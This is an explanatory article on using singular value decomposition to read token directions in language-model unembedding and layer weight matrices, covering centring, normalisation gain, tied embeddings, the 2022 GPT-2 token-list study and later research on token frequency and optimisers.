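# Singular value decomposition of unembedding matrices: reading token directions in language models

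## From hidden state to token scores: the unembedding matrix and its singular vectors

The unembedding matrix is the last weight matrix in a language model. It converts the model's internal state at a given point in a text into a score for every string in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which string the model is likely to produce next. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into a ranked series of directions. Each direction assigns a number to every string in the vocabulary, so a researcher can print it as a list of words and word fragments. This requires only the weights and the vocabulary, without running the model. Researchers have interpreted these lists as signs of meaning, writing style, word frequency, and the model's training text.

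### Tokens, hidden states and logits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. At each position, the model holds a list of d numbers called the hidden state, which its layers revise one after another. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state after the last layer.

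The unembedding matrix W has one row of d numbers for each of the N tokens, so its size is N × d. The score of token t, known as its logit, is the dot product of the token's row w_t with the hidden state h:

ℓ_t = w_t · h, or ℓ = Wh for all tokens at once.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_t = exp(ℓ_t) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

The ratio of two probabilities is exp(ℓ_t − ℓ_s), which depends only on the difference between the two logits. Adding the same number to every logit therefore changes no probability. (Between the last layer and W, the model also normalises the hidden state. Until that step comes up below, h stands for the state as W receives it.)

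Programmers usually call W the LM head, short for language-modelling head, and some papers call it the output embedding matrix. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both of these open-weight models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and hidden states of 2,880 numbers. W therefore has about 579 million weights, roughly a ninth of the 5.13 billion parameters that gpt-oss-120b uses to process each token. Because all 201,088 logits are computed from only 2,880 numbers, they can vary in at most 2,880 independent patterns, and the decomposition finds a set of such patterns.

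### The decomposition

The SVD writes W as a sum of d simple matrices:

W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

The right singular vector v_i is a direction in the space of hidden states and has d entries. The left singular vector u_i is the corresponding pattern over the vocabulary and has N entries, one per token. All these vectors have length one. The v_i are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u_i. The singular values σ_i are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. Numbering starts at 0, so the leading singular vector is vector 0.

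Multiplying both sides by a hidden state gives

ℓ = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · h) u_i.

The logits are a sum of the patterns u_i, each multiplied by σ_i and by the component of h along v_i. Moving h one unit along v_i therefore changes the logits by σ_i u_i, which has length σ_i. Vector 0 is the direction in which a unit step changes the logits most, vector 1 is the direction of largest change among those perpendicular to vector 0, and so on. Keeping only the first k terms of the sum also gives the closest approximation to W possible with k such terms, which is why the largest singular values are often considered the most important.

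The entries of u_i follow from the rows of W. Multiply W by v_i. Every term of the sum with a different index vanishes, because its right singular vector is perpendicular to v_i, and what remains is W v_i = σ_i u_i. Row t of this equation is w_t · v_i = σ_i u_i[t], so

u_i[t] = (w_t · v_i) / σ_i = ‖w_t‖ cos(θ) / σ_i,

where ‖w_t‖ is the length of the token's row and θ is the angle between the row and v_i. A token ranks high in u_i because its row points along v_i, because its row is long, or both. Since u_i has length one, it also follows that σ_i² is the sum of (w_t · v_i)² over the vocabulary. Every token counts equally in that sum: a string that no text ever contains has the same vote as "the".

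Software does not always store W with tokens as rows. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), for instance, defines the unembedding as a d × N matrix. Transposing W swaps the left and right singular vectors but leaves the singular values unchanged. In either layout, the singular vectors to print as tokens are the ones with N entries. PyTorch's *torch.linalg.svd* returns the left singular vectors as the columns of U and the right ones as the rows of Vh. By default, it computes a square N × N matrix U, which for gpt-oss-120b would take about 160 gigabytes in single precision. Setting full_matrices to False avoids this.

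### Four tokens, two directions

A model with four tokens and hidden states of two numbers is small enough to work through by hand.

| Token | Row of W | Entry of u_0 | Entry of u_1 | Row after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| flame | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| ice | (2, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | (0, −1) |
| snow | (2, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | (0, −1) |

The singular vectors are quickest to find from the small matrix WᵀW, which equals Σ_i σ_i² v_i v_iᵀ. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Here WᵀW has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so σ_0 = 4 with v_0 = (1, 0), and σ_1 = 2 with v_1 = (0, 1). Dividing each row's dot product with v_0 by 4 gives 0.5 for all four tokens. Dividing each row's dot product with v_1 by 2 gives 0.5 for fire and flame and −0.5 for ice and snow. Recombining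 these values recovers the original rows. For example, the row for fire is 4 × 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2, 1).

For the hidden state (3, 1), the logits are 7, 7, 5 and 5, and softmax gives fire and flame a probability of 0.44 each and ice and snow 0.06 each. Moving the hidden state along v_0 to (10, 1) raises every logit by 14, to 21, 21, 19 and 19, so the probabilities don't change. A much shorter move along v_1, from (3, 1) to (3, −1), gives logits of 5, 5, 7 and 7, which makes ice and snow the likely tokens instead. In this matrix, v_0 has the largest singular value but no effect on the probabilities, which depend only on the hidden state's component along v_1, whose singular value is half as large.

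### Centring

Centring subtracts the average row of W from every row, which removes the part of W that can only raise or lower all logits together. In the example, the average row is (2, 0), and the centred rows in the last column of the table have singular values 2 and 0. The hot–cold vector is unchanged and moves up to first place, while the old vector 0 disappears.

Subtracting the same vector a from every row of the unembedding matrix leaves the token probabilities unchanged, whether or not a is the average row. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) give the short proof in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. The subtraction lowers every logit by the same amount, a · h, and the softmax cancels it. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that for the average row μ, this amount is the mean logit.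 They centre the matrix after every training step to stop logits from growing too large, which doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss.

Centring lowers the sum of the squared singular values by N‖μ‖², which measures how much of W the average row accounts for. In the example, this is 4 × 4 = 16 out of a total of 20. The average row in the example lies exactly along v_0, so centring removes that vector and leaves the other unchanged. In a trained model, the average row usually has some component along many singular vectors, and centring shifts all of those a little.

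Centring also ensures that every u_i with a nonzero singular value has both positive and negative entries. The columns of a centred matrix sum to zero, so the entries of each such u_i do too. Without centring, all of a vector's entries can have the same sign, as those of u_0 do in the table.

Centring the unembedding matrix of a Gemma 2 model changes its predictions unless the shift is corrected. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on its second series of open models, describes a soft cap that replaces each final logit ℓ with 30 tanh(ℓ/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. The cap compresses large logits more than small ones, so a shared shift no longer cancels. Logits of 25 and 20 come out 3.0 apart, but lowering both by 20, to 5 and 0, makes them come out 4.95 apart. Kadav and colleagues note that adding the shared amount back before the cap corrects this. A researcher who only wants to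 print token lists can centre the matrix without the correction.

### Row length

All four rows in the example have the same length, so their ranking depends only on their directions. Real rows differ in length, and a long row can outrank a shorter one that is more closely aligned with the direction being compared. For example, against the direction (0, 1), the row (3, 2) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 0.55, so it ranks above the row (0, 1), which has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 1.

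Row length also affects logits when a model runs. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), a study of models that slip into the wrong language, found that tokens from languages with plentiful training text tend to have longer rows, which can lift their logits above those of tokens whose direction fits the hidden state better. Dividing each logit by the length of its token's row ranks tokens by direction only. Row length explained only some of the language errors.

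Dividing by row length also works for singular vectors, since u_i[t] / ‖w_t‖ is the cosine between the row and the direction, up to the constant σ_i. But a token that rarely appeared in training may have a short row whose direction means little, and dividing by a small length moves such tokens up the list. The result also depends on whether the rows were centred first, because centring changes their lengths (in the example, from √5 to 1). It is easy to print the list with and without the division, and a theme that appears in only one version is probably due in part to row length.

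The relation between row length and token frequency varies between models, so long rows don't always mark common tokens. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, plotted row length against token frequency for OLMo-1B, a fully open model, after 20 billion tokens of training. Length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and fell for the most frequent tokens. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports almost no rank correlation (0.03) between token frequency and the length of the output rows in Qwen3.8-27B.

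### Which end is the top

Replacing u_1 and v_1 with −u_1 and −v_1 gives an equally valid pair, because the minus signs cancel in the product u_1 v_1ᵀ and W stays the same. In the example, fire and flame have entries of −0.5 after this sign flip, while ice and snow have 0.5. A program that prints the tokens with the highest entries would show the hot tokens before the flip and the cold ones after it.

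Nothing in the matrix prefers one version. PyTorch warns in its documentation that different hardware and software may compute different singular vectors for this reason. The choice has no bearing on the model either, since a hidden state can lie on either side of zero along v_1 and raises the hot tokens in one case and the cold ones in the other. So "top" and "bottom" are labels that the software assigns. A token list, meaning the tokens with the most extreme entries at one end of a left singular vector, is half of what that vector contains, and sometimes the other half is what makes sense of it. "Fire, flame" on its own could be a list about burning or about light. Next to "ice, snow" it is about temperature. (Vectors with nearly equal singular values raise a separate difficulty, because they can mix.)

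### The normalisation gain

The model normalises the hidden state just before multiplying it by W. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the state by its scale s, the root mean square of its d coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate j by a learned weight γ_j. These weights are called the normalisation gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a learned constant to each coordinate at the end.

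The gain is applied to the hidden state before W, so including it in W can change the singular vectors or their order. Suppose the four-token model has a gain of 1 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second. Multiplying each column of W by its gain makes the rows (2, 4), (2, 4), (2, −4) and (2, −4), and WᵀW then has 16 and 64 on its diagonal. The hot–cold direction now comes first, with a singular value of 8, even before centring, and the direction that treats all tokens alike comes second. Only the order changes here because the columns of W are orthogonal. When they are not, the gain usually changes the directions too.

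A model's predictions alone do not determine the singular vectors of its unembedding matrix. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) attributes this to a symmetry of softmax. Any invertible change of coordinates on the hidden states leaves every probability the same if the output matrix is adjusted to compensate. In a numerical check with ten classes, 1,000 random hidden states and 100 random changes of coordinates, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Yet the 100 adjusted matrices have different SVDs. A ranking by singular value is therefore meaningful only relative to a choice of how to measure length in hidden-state space.

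Folding the gain into W gives a reasonable way to compare step sizes across directions. Dividing by s gives every hidden state nearly the same length, √d, so they all lie close to one sphere and a step of a given size means the same thing in every direction. The gain then stretches some coordinates and shrinks others. Folding it into W measures steps on the sphere rather than on the stretched shape. The comparison is still imperfect, because hidden states from real text are not spread evenly over the sphere and W has no information about where they lie.

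### The computation step by step

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, describes a computation that accounts for both the gain and the average row. It ends with the sorted directions because Xu uses it to measure how directions affect predictions. Two further steps turn these directions into token lists.

1. Hold the scale s at its value for the hidden state in question. The scale depends on the hidden state, so the path to the logits is not quite linear until s is fixed. A single common factor cannot change the order of the singular values.
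2. Fold in the gain by multiplying column j of W by γ_j.
3. Subtract the average row. In a model with LayerNorm, also drop the one direction that the subtraction of the mean wipes out, in which all coordinates rise or fall together. Pythia-1B, an open research model with hidden states of 2,048 numbers, then has a matrix of 50,304 × 2,047. RMSNorm subtracts no mean, so Llama-3.1-8B keeps all 4,096 of its directions.
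4. Form the d × d matrix WᵀW from the processed W. It is a sum over tokens, so a program can add it up over blocks of rows without treating the whole vocabulary at once.
5. Compute the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are the v_i, and take square roots of the eigenvalues to get the σ_i. Sort from largest to smallest.
6. Recover each left singular vector as u_i = W v_i / σ_i. If σ_i is zero, the direction moves no logit relative to another and has no token list.
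7. Sort the entries of u_i and print the tokens at both ends.

Precision matters in the fourth step. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of W's singular values, so a direction 10,000 times weaker than the strongest has an eigenvalue 100 million times smaller, a difference too large for single-precision arithmetic to resolve. Xu accumulates the matrix in double precision, which matters little for the leading singular vectors but is essential for studying those with the smallest singular values, as Xu does.

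Xu also keeps every row of the matrix, including reserved entries and padding that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, never produces. The model gives the padding rows a total probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷ on average, but they affect the singular values like any other row. They could also appear in a token list, where they may print as blanks.

The folding and centring that Xu uses are also on by default in the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, a software library that researchers use to study the inside of language models. The stated reason for centring is that a component that adds the same amount to every logit looks influential but is not.

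The shorter route is to decompose the matrix exactly as the model file stores it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) does this in five lines of code, without folding or centring, and prints the 20 highest entries of each of the first 30 left singular vectors. This decomposes the stored matrix correctly but leaves open how the ranking relates to the model's predictions. For the four-token model, the first list would contain all four tokens, tied. The second would start with either the hot pair or the cold pair, depending on which sign the software happened to return.

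Miyashita justifies reading the singular vectors as the basic axes of word choice by noting that normalisation puts every hidden state on a sphere, so that only its direction matters. However, the states lie on a sphere only before the gain is applied, and the stored matrix receives them afterwards, so the argument supports folding the gain into the matrix. How much difference this makes depends on the model, and running both methods to check takes minutes. They give almost the same token lists when the gain is nearly uniform and the average row is short, but may differ otherwise.

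### Tied embeddings

A language model also has an input embedding matrix, which gives each token the d numbers with which it enters the first layer and so also has one row per token. Many models use a single matrix for both input and output, which is called tying the embeddings. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first open models, says this was done to reduce model size. The proportional saving is larger in small models. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two separate matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million, but 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Accordingly, smaller models tend to tie their embeddings and larger ones tend to keep two matrices. GPT-2 ties them, and the Qwen3 family ties them up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the gpt-oss models keep two matrices. For gpt-oss,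 OpenAI counts 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together, twice the 579 million in a single matrix.

When the input and output matrices are separate, W is used only to compute logits, so it is reasonable to call it an output dictionary. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in these untied models a token's input row and output row are largely orthogonal. In a tied model, the same row is both the token's input embedding and the vector used to compute its logit from the last hidden state, so a pattern in the singular vectors could come from either use. For example, if a singular vector's token list groups words in an archaic spelling, the model may need to raise their logits together, or it may need to represent them similarly as input.

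Lopardo and colleagues tested whether a tied matrix, which serves as both embedding and unembedding, is more similar to an untied model's input matrix or its output matrix. They compared tied and untied training runs of OLMo-1B. Because independently trained models use different coordinates, they first fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other and then took the average cosine between matching rows. The tied matrix scored 0.719 against the untied output matrix and 0.525 against the untied input matrix. Comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave 0.637 and 0.507. The likely cause is that about 70% of the learning signal reaching the shared matrix early in training came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's signal by five had a small effect in the expected direction. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222 and similarity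 to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369.

The comparison is limited because the two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data and there was only one run of each kind. Still, both pairs of models support the same conclusion, as does the direct measurement of the learning signal. A tied matrix seems to be mainly an output matrix with a substantial amount of something else mixed in, and the SVD cannot separate the two. Folding in the gain helps a little, because the gain acts only on the output side and the folded matrix is no longer the one the first layer uses. Subtracting the average row is harmless at the output, where softmax cancels it, but it would change what every token feeds into the first layer, so a tied model centred this way still needs the original matrix for its input.

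## GPT-2, 2022: reading singular vectors of internal weights as token lists

In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI safety company Conjecture published *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, a study of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 that popularized printing singular vectors as token lists. They decomposed the weight matrices inside the model's layers and used the embedding matrix only to translate the resulting directions into tokens. Later work, such as Miyashita's, decomposes the unembedding matrix itself. The lists look similar, but Millidge and Black's describe what a single layer reads or writes.

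### Translating internal states and weights into tokens

GPT-2 is a transformer, and each of its layers adds something to the hidden state. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied the unembedding matrix to hidden states from the middle layers, as if the model had stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens. Very early layers often gave nonsense, and later ones gave increasingly good predictions. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction at one stage was "oreceptor", before it changed to "oregressive".

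The logit lens depends on the layers sharing roughly the same coordinates, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. nostalgebraist suggested that they do because each layer only adds to the state it receives. The method doesn't work equally well everywhere. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

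Dar, Geva and colleagues extended the idea from hidden states to weights in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). Many weight vectors inside a layer have d entries, like a hidden state, so multiplying them by the embedding matrix also gives a score for every token. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and converted the changes in its weights to token scores in this way, the highest-scoring tokens were words that express opinions about films.

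Much of this work involved reading the weights of individual neurons. Millidge and Black tried the code and judged the published examples "quite cherrypicked", because most neurons produced token lists that mixed unrelated themes. They proposed reading singular vectors instead.

### The method

Each layer of GPT-2 has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of heads, which carry information from one text position to another. A head's QK matrix determines which positions it takes information from, and its OV matrix determines what information it carries. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the output to the hidden state. Millidge and Black worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer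 and hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

1. Compute the SVD of an OV matrix or of an MLP input or output matrix.
2. Keep the singular vectors that have d entries, usually the right ones.
3. Multiply each such vector r by the embedding matrix, which in GPT-2 is also the unembedding matrix W. The product Wr has one score per token.
4. Print the tokens with the highest scores.

Decomposing W itself leads to the same kind of product, since W v_i = σ_i u_i, but the direction then comes from W rather than from a layer's matrix. In the GPT-2 study, the singular value measures how strongly a layer's matrix acts on its input, so a high-ranking direction doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the logits. Centring W doesn't change these lists, because it shifts every entry of Wr by the same amount.

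TransformerLens includes this method as a module, *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*. According to its documentation, numerical instability makes results differ between devices, and the default settings do not reproduce the 2022 lists very well. The poor match with the 2022 lists may be because the library folds the normalisation gain by default, which also changes the weights inside the layers.

### Writing, fire and ice

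In layer 22, head 10, most of the lists were about written culture and media. Vector 1 listed words about writing, vectors 2 and 3 words about recording, vectors 4 and 5 journals, newspapers and reading, and vector 6 social media, especially Twitter. Millidge and Black often found that a head had a broad subject and its singular vectors covered different aspects of it. Head 8 in the same layer covered countries, cities and other places, but one of its vectors listed computer operating systems. Other heads had no common subject, and head 2 gave mostly punctuation patterns and lists without a recognisable theme.

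The tokens at the two ends of a vector were usually related, such as words for hearing at one end and listening at the other. Which end counts as positive is arbitrary. Sometimes the two ends were opposites, as in layer 22, head 3, where one had words for fire and the other had words for ice. Millidge and Black suggested that a model can store opposites along one direction with little loss because both are rarely relevant at once in a text. They did not test whether the hidden states contain such pairs.

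Vector 0, the direction with the largest singular value, almost always had the most common tokens at one end and the least common at the other, so it was usually the least informative about meaning.

The MLP matrices also gave themed lists, including politics and online business. Each layer has only one MLP, so there was less room to cherry-pick examples than among the model's 384 attention heads. The MLP lists also stayed coherent further down the ranking than the OV lists. An OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has only 64 nonzero singular values, while the MLP matrices have close to the full 1,024, but the MLP lists had mostly lost any clear theme by about the hundredth vector. In the early layers, many of the readable lists grouped tokens by form more than meaning, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers or fragments of words.

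The method failed on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suspected that these matrices mostly handle syntax and position. For example, a head that looks for whatever followed the previous occurrence of a word does this for any word, so no particular set of tokens describes it.

### Labelling by hand and with GPT-3

To measure how common coherent lists were, Millidge and Black labelled the token lists for the first 40 directions of the MLP input matrix in all 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. Labelling all 960 lists took about six hours, or about 22 seconds each. They counted a list as coherent if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme. They rejected most borderline cases and lists that clearly had several themes.

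The share of coherent lists rose almost steadily from the early layers to the late ones. The first vector in the ranking was uninterpretable, the middle ones were the most readable, and the share of coherent lists fell again among the weaker ones. In the later layers, about 70–80% of the top 50 vectors were interpretable. This figure is separate from the threshold for counting a single list as coherent, which happens to be the same. The authors called their labels noisy and often debatable, and they gave no measure of agreement between labellers.

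Hand labelling was too slow for larger models, so the researchers used GPT-3. They asked it what most of the words in a list had in common, presenting the task as a verbal aptitude test with a few worked examples. They then used a second prompt, the verifier, to check whether the proposed theme was correct, and counted a direction as interpretable only if both answers agreed. They applied this method to the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large.

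GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the worked examples. With too many positive examples, it invented themes for meaningless lists, and with too many negative ones, it rejected every list. If an example was about fire, GPT-3 tended to label other lists as being about fire too. Sampling several answers didn't help, because GPT-3 was confident even when it was wrong. The verifier removed some invented themes but also rejected sensible ones, and Millidge and Black thought a bias towards finding meaning remained.

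GPT-3 classed about 70–80% of directions as interpretable in all three models. The share typically rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. Unlike the hand labels, the automatic labels showed no dip at the first vectors and no decline over the first 30. The study called this "a major inconsistency" and did not resolve it.

An example in the prompt probably led GPT-3 to accept lists from the first vectors that the human labellers had rejected. This first worked example is a list of 15 very common tokens, including "the", "and", a comma and a full stop. The answer given is that most of them are prepositions, though only five are. Leading vectors often produce this kind of list. The lack of a decline in later vectors may be due partly to stopping at 30 directions instead of 40, and partly to GPT-3's tendency to invent themes.

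The labels also depend heavily on the threshold. The verifier's prompt includes a list with "balloon", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA", and gives "no shared semantic meaning" as the correct reading. Ten of the list's 15 entries (67%) relate to flight or wind, just below the threshold for hand labelling. Both methods found a rise from early to late layers, so that rise is better supported than any particular percentage.

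### Random matrices and the deleted fire direction

People can find themes in arbitrary word lists, so Millidge and Black applied the same method to matrices of random Gaussian numbers. They saw no semantic structure in the lists. The singular vectors of such a matrix point in random directions, which suggests that the embedding matrix does not produce themed lists from just any direction. But Millidge and Black gave no count, and they did not report how often GPT-3 found themes in the random lists, which would have directly measured GPT-3's bias toward finding them. The comparison also does not show whether singular vectors are better units than other directions in the trained matrix, such as mixtures of its leading vectors.

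*Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compares the singular values of trained transformer matrices with those that random matrix theory predicts, and treats departures from the prediction as evidence of learning. It found pronounced departures among both the largest and the smallest singular values.

A themed list does not prove that the model uses the direction, so Millidge and Black also removed individual directions from the weights. Subtracting one term of the SVD is enough:

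M′ = M − σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

This leaves M's other singular vectors and singular values unchanged. They deleted the fire direction from the OV matrix of layer 22, head 3, and gave the model a prompt that made "fire" the obvious next word. The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other directions from the same head. Deleting a direction they had labelled "ice" raised the log-probability of "fire" on that prompt.

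The result links a token list to a specific effect on the output, at least for this direction and prompt. However, removing one direction from one head or MLP rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which the authors attributed to processing being spread across many parts of the network. They had hoped to use such deletions to remove harmful knowledge from models, and concluded that this would require coordinated edits in several places.

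### Singular vectors of internal weights in 2025 and 2026

Later studies kept the singular vectors but relied less on token lists to identify their function. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. For each of three tasks, they trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. The first task was to complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with the right name. With about 9% of the directions, the model's predictions matched the original ones 77% of the time. On a task about choosing larger numbers, they kept about 5% of the directions, and the predictions matched only 33% of the time.

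The directions the masks selected preserved predictions better than those with the largest singular values. Ahmad and colleagues also found directions that raised the logits of "he" or "she", and changing the model's internal state along them reversed the predicted pronoun every time. This effect was stronger than that of the fire deletion, but the task had only two possible answers.

These studies assume that singular vectors match a model's features, the properties it represents as directions, such as whether a word is a name. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when this should happen. They built a small model with 20 known features in 10 dimensions and trained one attention head to respond when feature x was present at one position and feature y at another. The head's leading left singular vector came to align with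 x, and its leading right singular vector with y.

They also proved a general version of this result. If a head responds to only one such pair, its QK matrix has a single nonzero singular value after training, with singular vectors

u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x and v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y,

where Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how the features at each position are spread through the space. If they are spread evenly, both matrices are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors point exactly along x and y. With uneven features, alignment becomes approximate. In simulations that covered the range of unevenness measured in GPT-2, the average cosine stayed above 0.75 even near the upper end. A head could also learn several pairs at once, because the important features moved towards being perpendicular during training.

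The features in real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of a head's attention to a given position, as they should if singular vectors match features. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough for the heads they examined on the name task, and the largest contributions often came from vectors with small singular values. A few vectors were no longer enough when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values.

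Token lists had failed for these QK matrices in 2022. An unreadable list therefore doesn't show that a direction has no function. However, the theorem does not extend directly to the unembedding matrix, because it concerns a head trained to respond to a particular pair of features, while the unembedding matrix has to score the whole vocabulary.

The translation into tokens is also less reliable in early layers. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, added directions from the weights of Gemma-2-2B to its hidden states and compared the resulting logit changes with those the unembedding matrix predicted. For MLP output directions, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and about 0.91 in the last. Millidge and Black found fewer readable lists in early layers, perhaps partly because later layers transform what the early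 ones write.

Manvi and Tajreen also tested how much of a layer's output on Wikipedia text lay along its singular vectors. In the MLP of layer 12, the singular vectors of the whole output matrix captured on average only 1.5 percentage points more of the output's squared length than random directions did. Splitting the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposing each block separately raised the advantage to 12.2 points. In the last layer, the two methods did about equally well. The leading singular vectors of a whole matrix can therefore miss much of the layer's output in practice.

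Even where the translation works, a short token list describes only part of a direction. When Millidge and Black converted the top tokens of a singular vector back into a direction, its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) addressed a similar problem in CLIP, which relates images to text. A singular vector for "a red apple" might be close to "red" or "apple", and choosing the nearest label would lose the combination, so they described each vector as a weighted sum of a few related concepts.

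Other researchers now look for readable directions without the SVD. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) still translates weights into tokens, but rotates a neuron's weight vector until a few tokens stand out sharply. In its evaluations, this worked better than sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a model's internal states into features. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* (2026) uses training to split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into parts, then checks the parts against text on which they are active. The SVD still has the advantage of needing no training. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) use it to pair the input pattern that an MLP direction detects with the output it produces, and measure how much each pair contributes to GPT-2's predictions.

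## The leading singular vector and token frequency

An unembedding matrix often has one singular value far above the rest, and the corresponding left singular vector tends to sort the vocabulary by how common each token is. Millidge and Black noticed the same ordering in the matrices inside GPT-2's layers. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) reports it for Meta's open Llama 2 models. With the gain folded in, the unembedding matrix of the 13-billion-parameter version has a single large singular value followed by a tail that drops only at its end. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions look similar. Cancedda notes in passing that the first singular vector is "highly representative of token frequency" but gives no correlation.

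Without centring, Miyashita found σ_0 to be 5.9 times σ_1 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B. The leading token list of GPT-OSS-120B includes the comma, "and", "the" and "to". (Gemma's has spellings from old books, which could be the rare end of a similar ordering.)

### How training pulls and pushes the rows

During training, the model computes a hidden state h, predicts the next token, and compares the prediction with the token t that actually follows. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, work out what this does to the rows of the matrix. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the updates are

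w_t ← w_t + η (1 − p_t) h for the token that follows, and

w_i ← w_i − η p_i h for every other token.

During training, the row of the correct token moves toward the hidden state, and all other rows move away from it. A very common token such as "the" is correct every few dozen positions, so its row often moves toward many different hidden states. A rare surname may go millions of positions without being correct, and in that time its row only moves away from hidden states, as the rows of all other incorrect tokens do.

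These pushes add up only if hidden states share a common component. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, measured this in a 130-million-parameter recurrent model that keeps its working state in one vector. States as much as 1,500 tokens apart had an average cosine of about 0.65, almost all of it due to their shared average. When this average state was multiplied by the unembedding matrix, the comma, "and", "the" and other frequent tokens scored highest. The average token embedding had a cosine of −0.62 with the average state, so it pointed largely the opposite way. This fits the idea that training pushes most rows away from the average state, although the evidence comes from a single run of an unusual architecture.

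Plain gradient descent leaves the average row of the unembedding matrix unchanged. Each update pulls the correct token's row toward the hidden state with weight 1 − p_t and pushes the other rows away with weights that add up to 1 − p_t, so the updates cancel when summed over the vocabulary.

The cancellation fails with Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the square of this estimate is roughly proportional to token frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore multiplies the rarer token's gradients by a factor about 100 times larger. This makes the updates to rare tokens' rows larger, and the average row drifts away from the typical hidden state.

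Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proves that without weight decay, gradient descent with momentum, Shampoo and Muon keep the average row fixed, while Adam, Adafactor and Lion make it drift. In a small classification test with 512 classes, the first three moved the average row by less than 10⁻¹⁵ and the other three by at least 0.36. An earlier paper, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021), reports that freezing only the rows of rare tokens during training reduced the tendency of all rows to crowd into a narrow cone.

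Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested their explanation by giving every token the same scaling factor, a change they call Coupled Adam. In a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text, the mean of the rows was 82% as long as a typical row under Adam and 3% as long under Coupled Adam. For models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, it was 40–45% as long under Adam and 3–14% as long under Coupled Adam.

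A long average row μ guarantees a large leading singular value. σ_0² is the largest value that the sum of (w_t · v)² over the vocabulary can take for any direction v of length one. Along μ, that sum is at least N‖μ‖², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. It follows that

σ_0 ≥ √N ‖μ‖.

The 125-million-parameter model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. When it is trained with Adam, its average row has length 2.14, so σ_0 must be at least about 480. With Coupled Adam, the average row has length 0.11 and the lower bound is 25.

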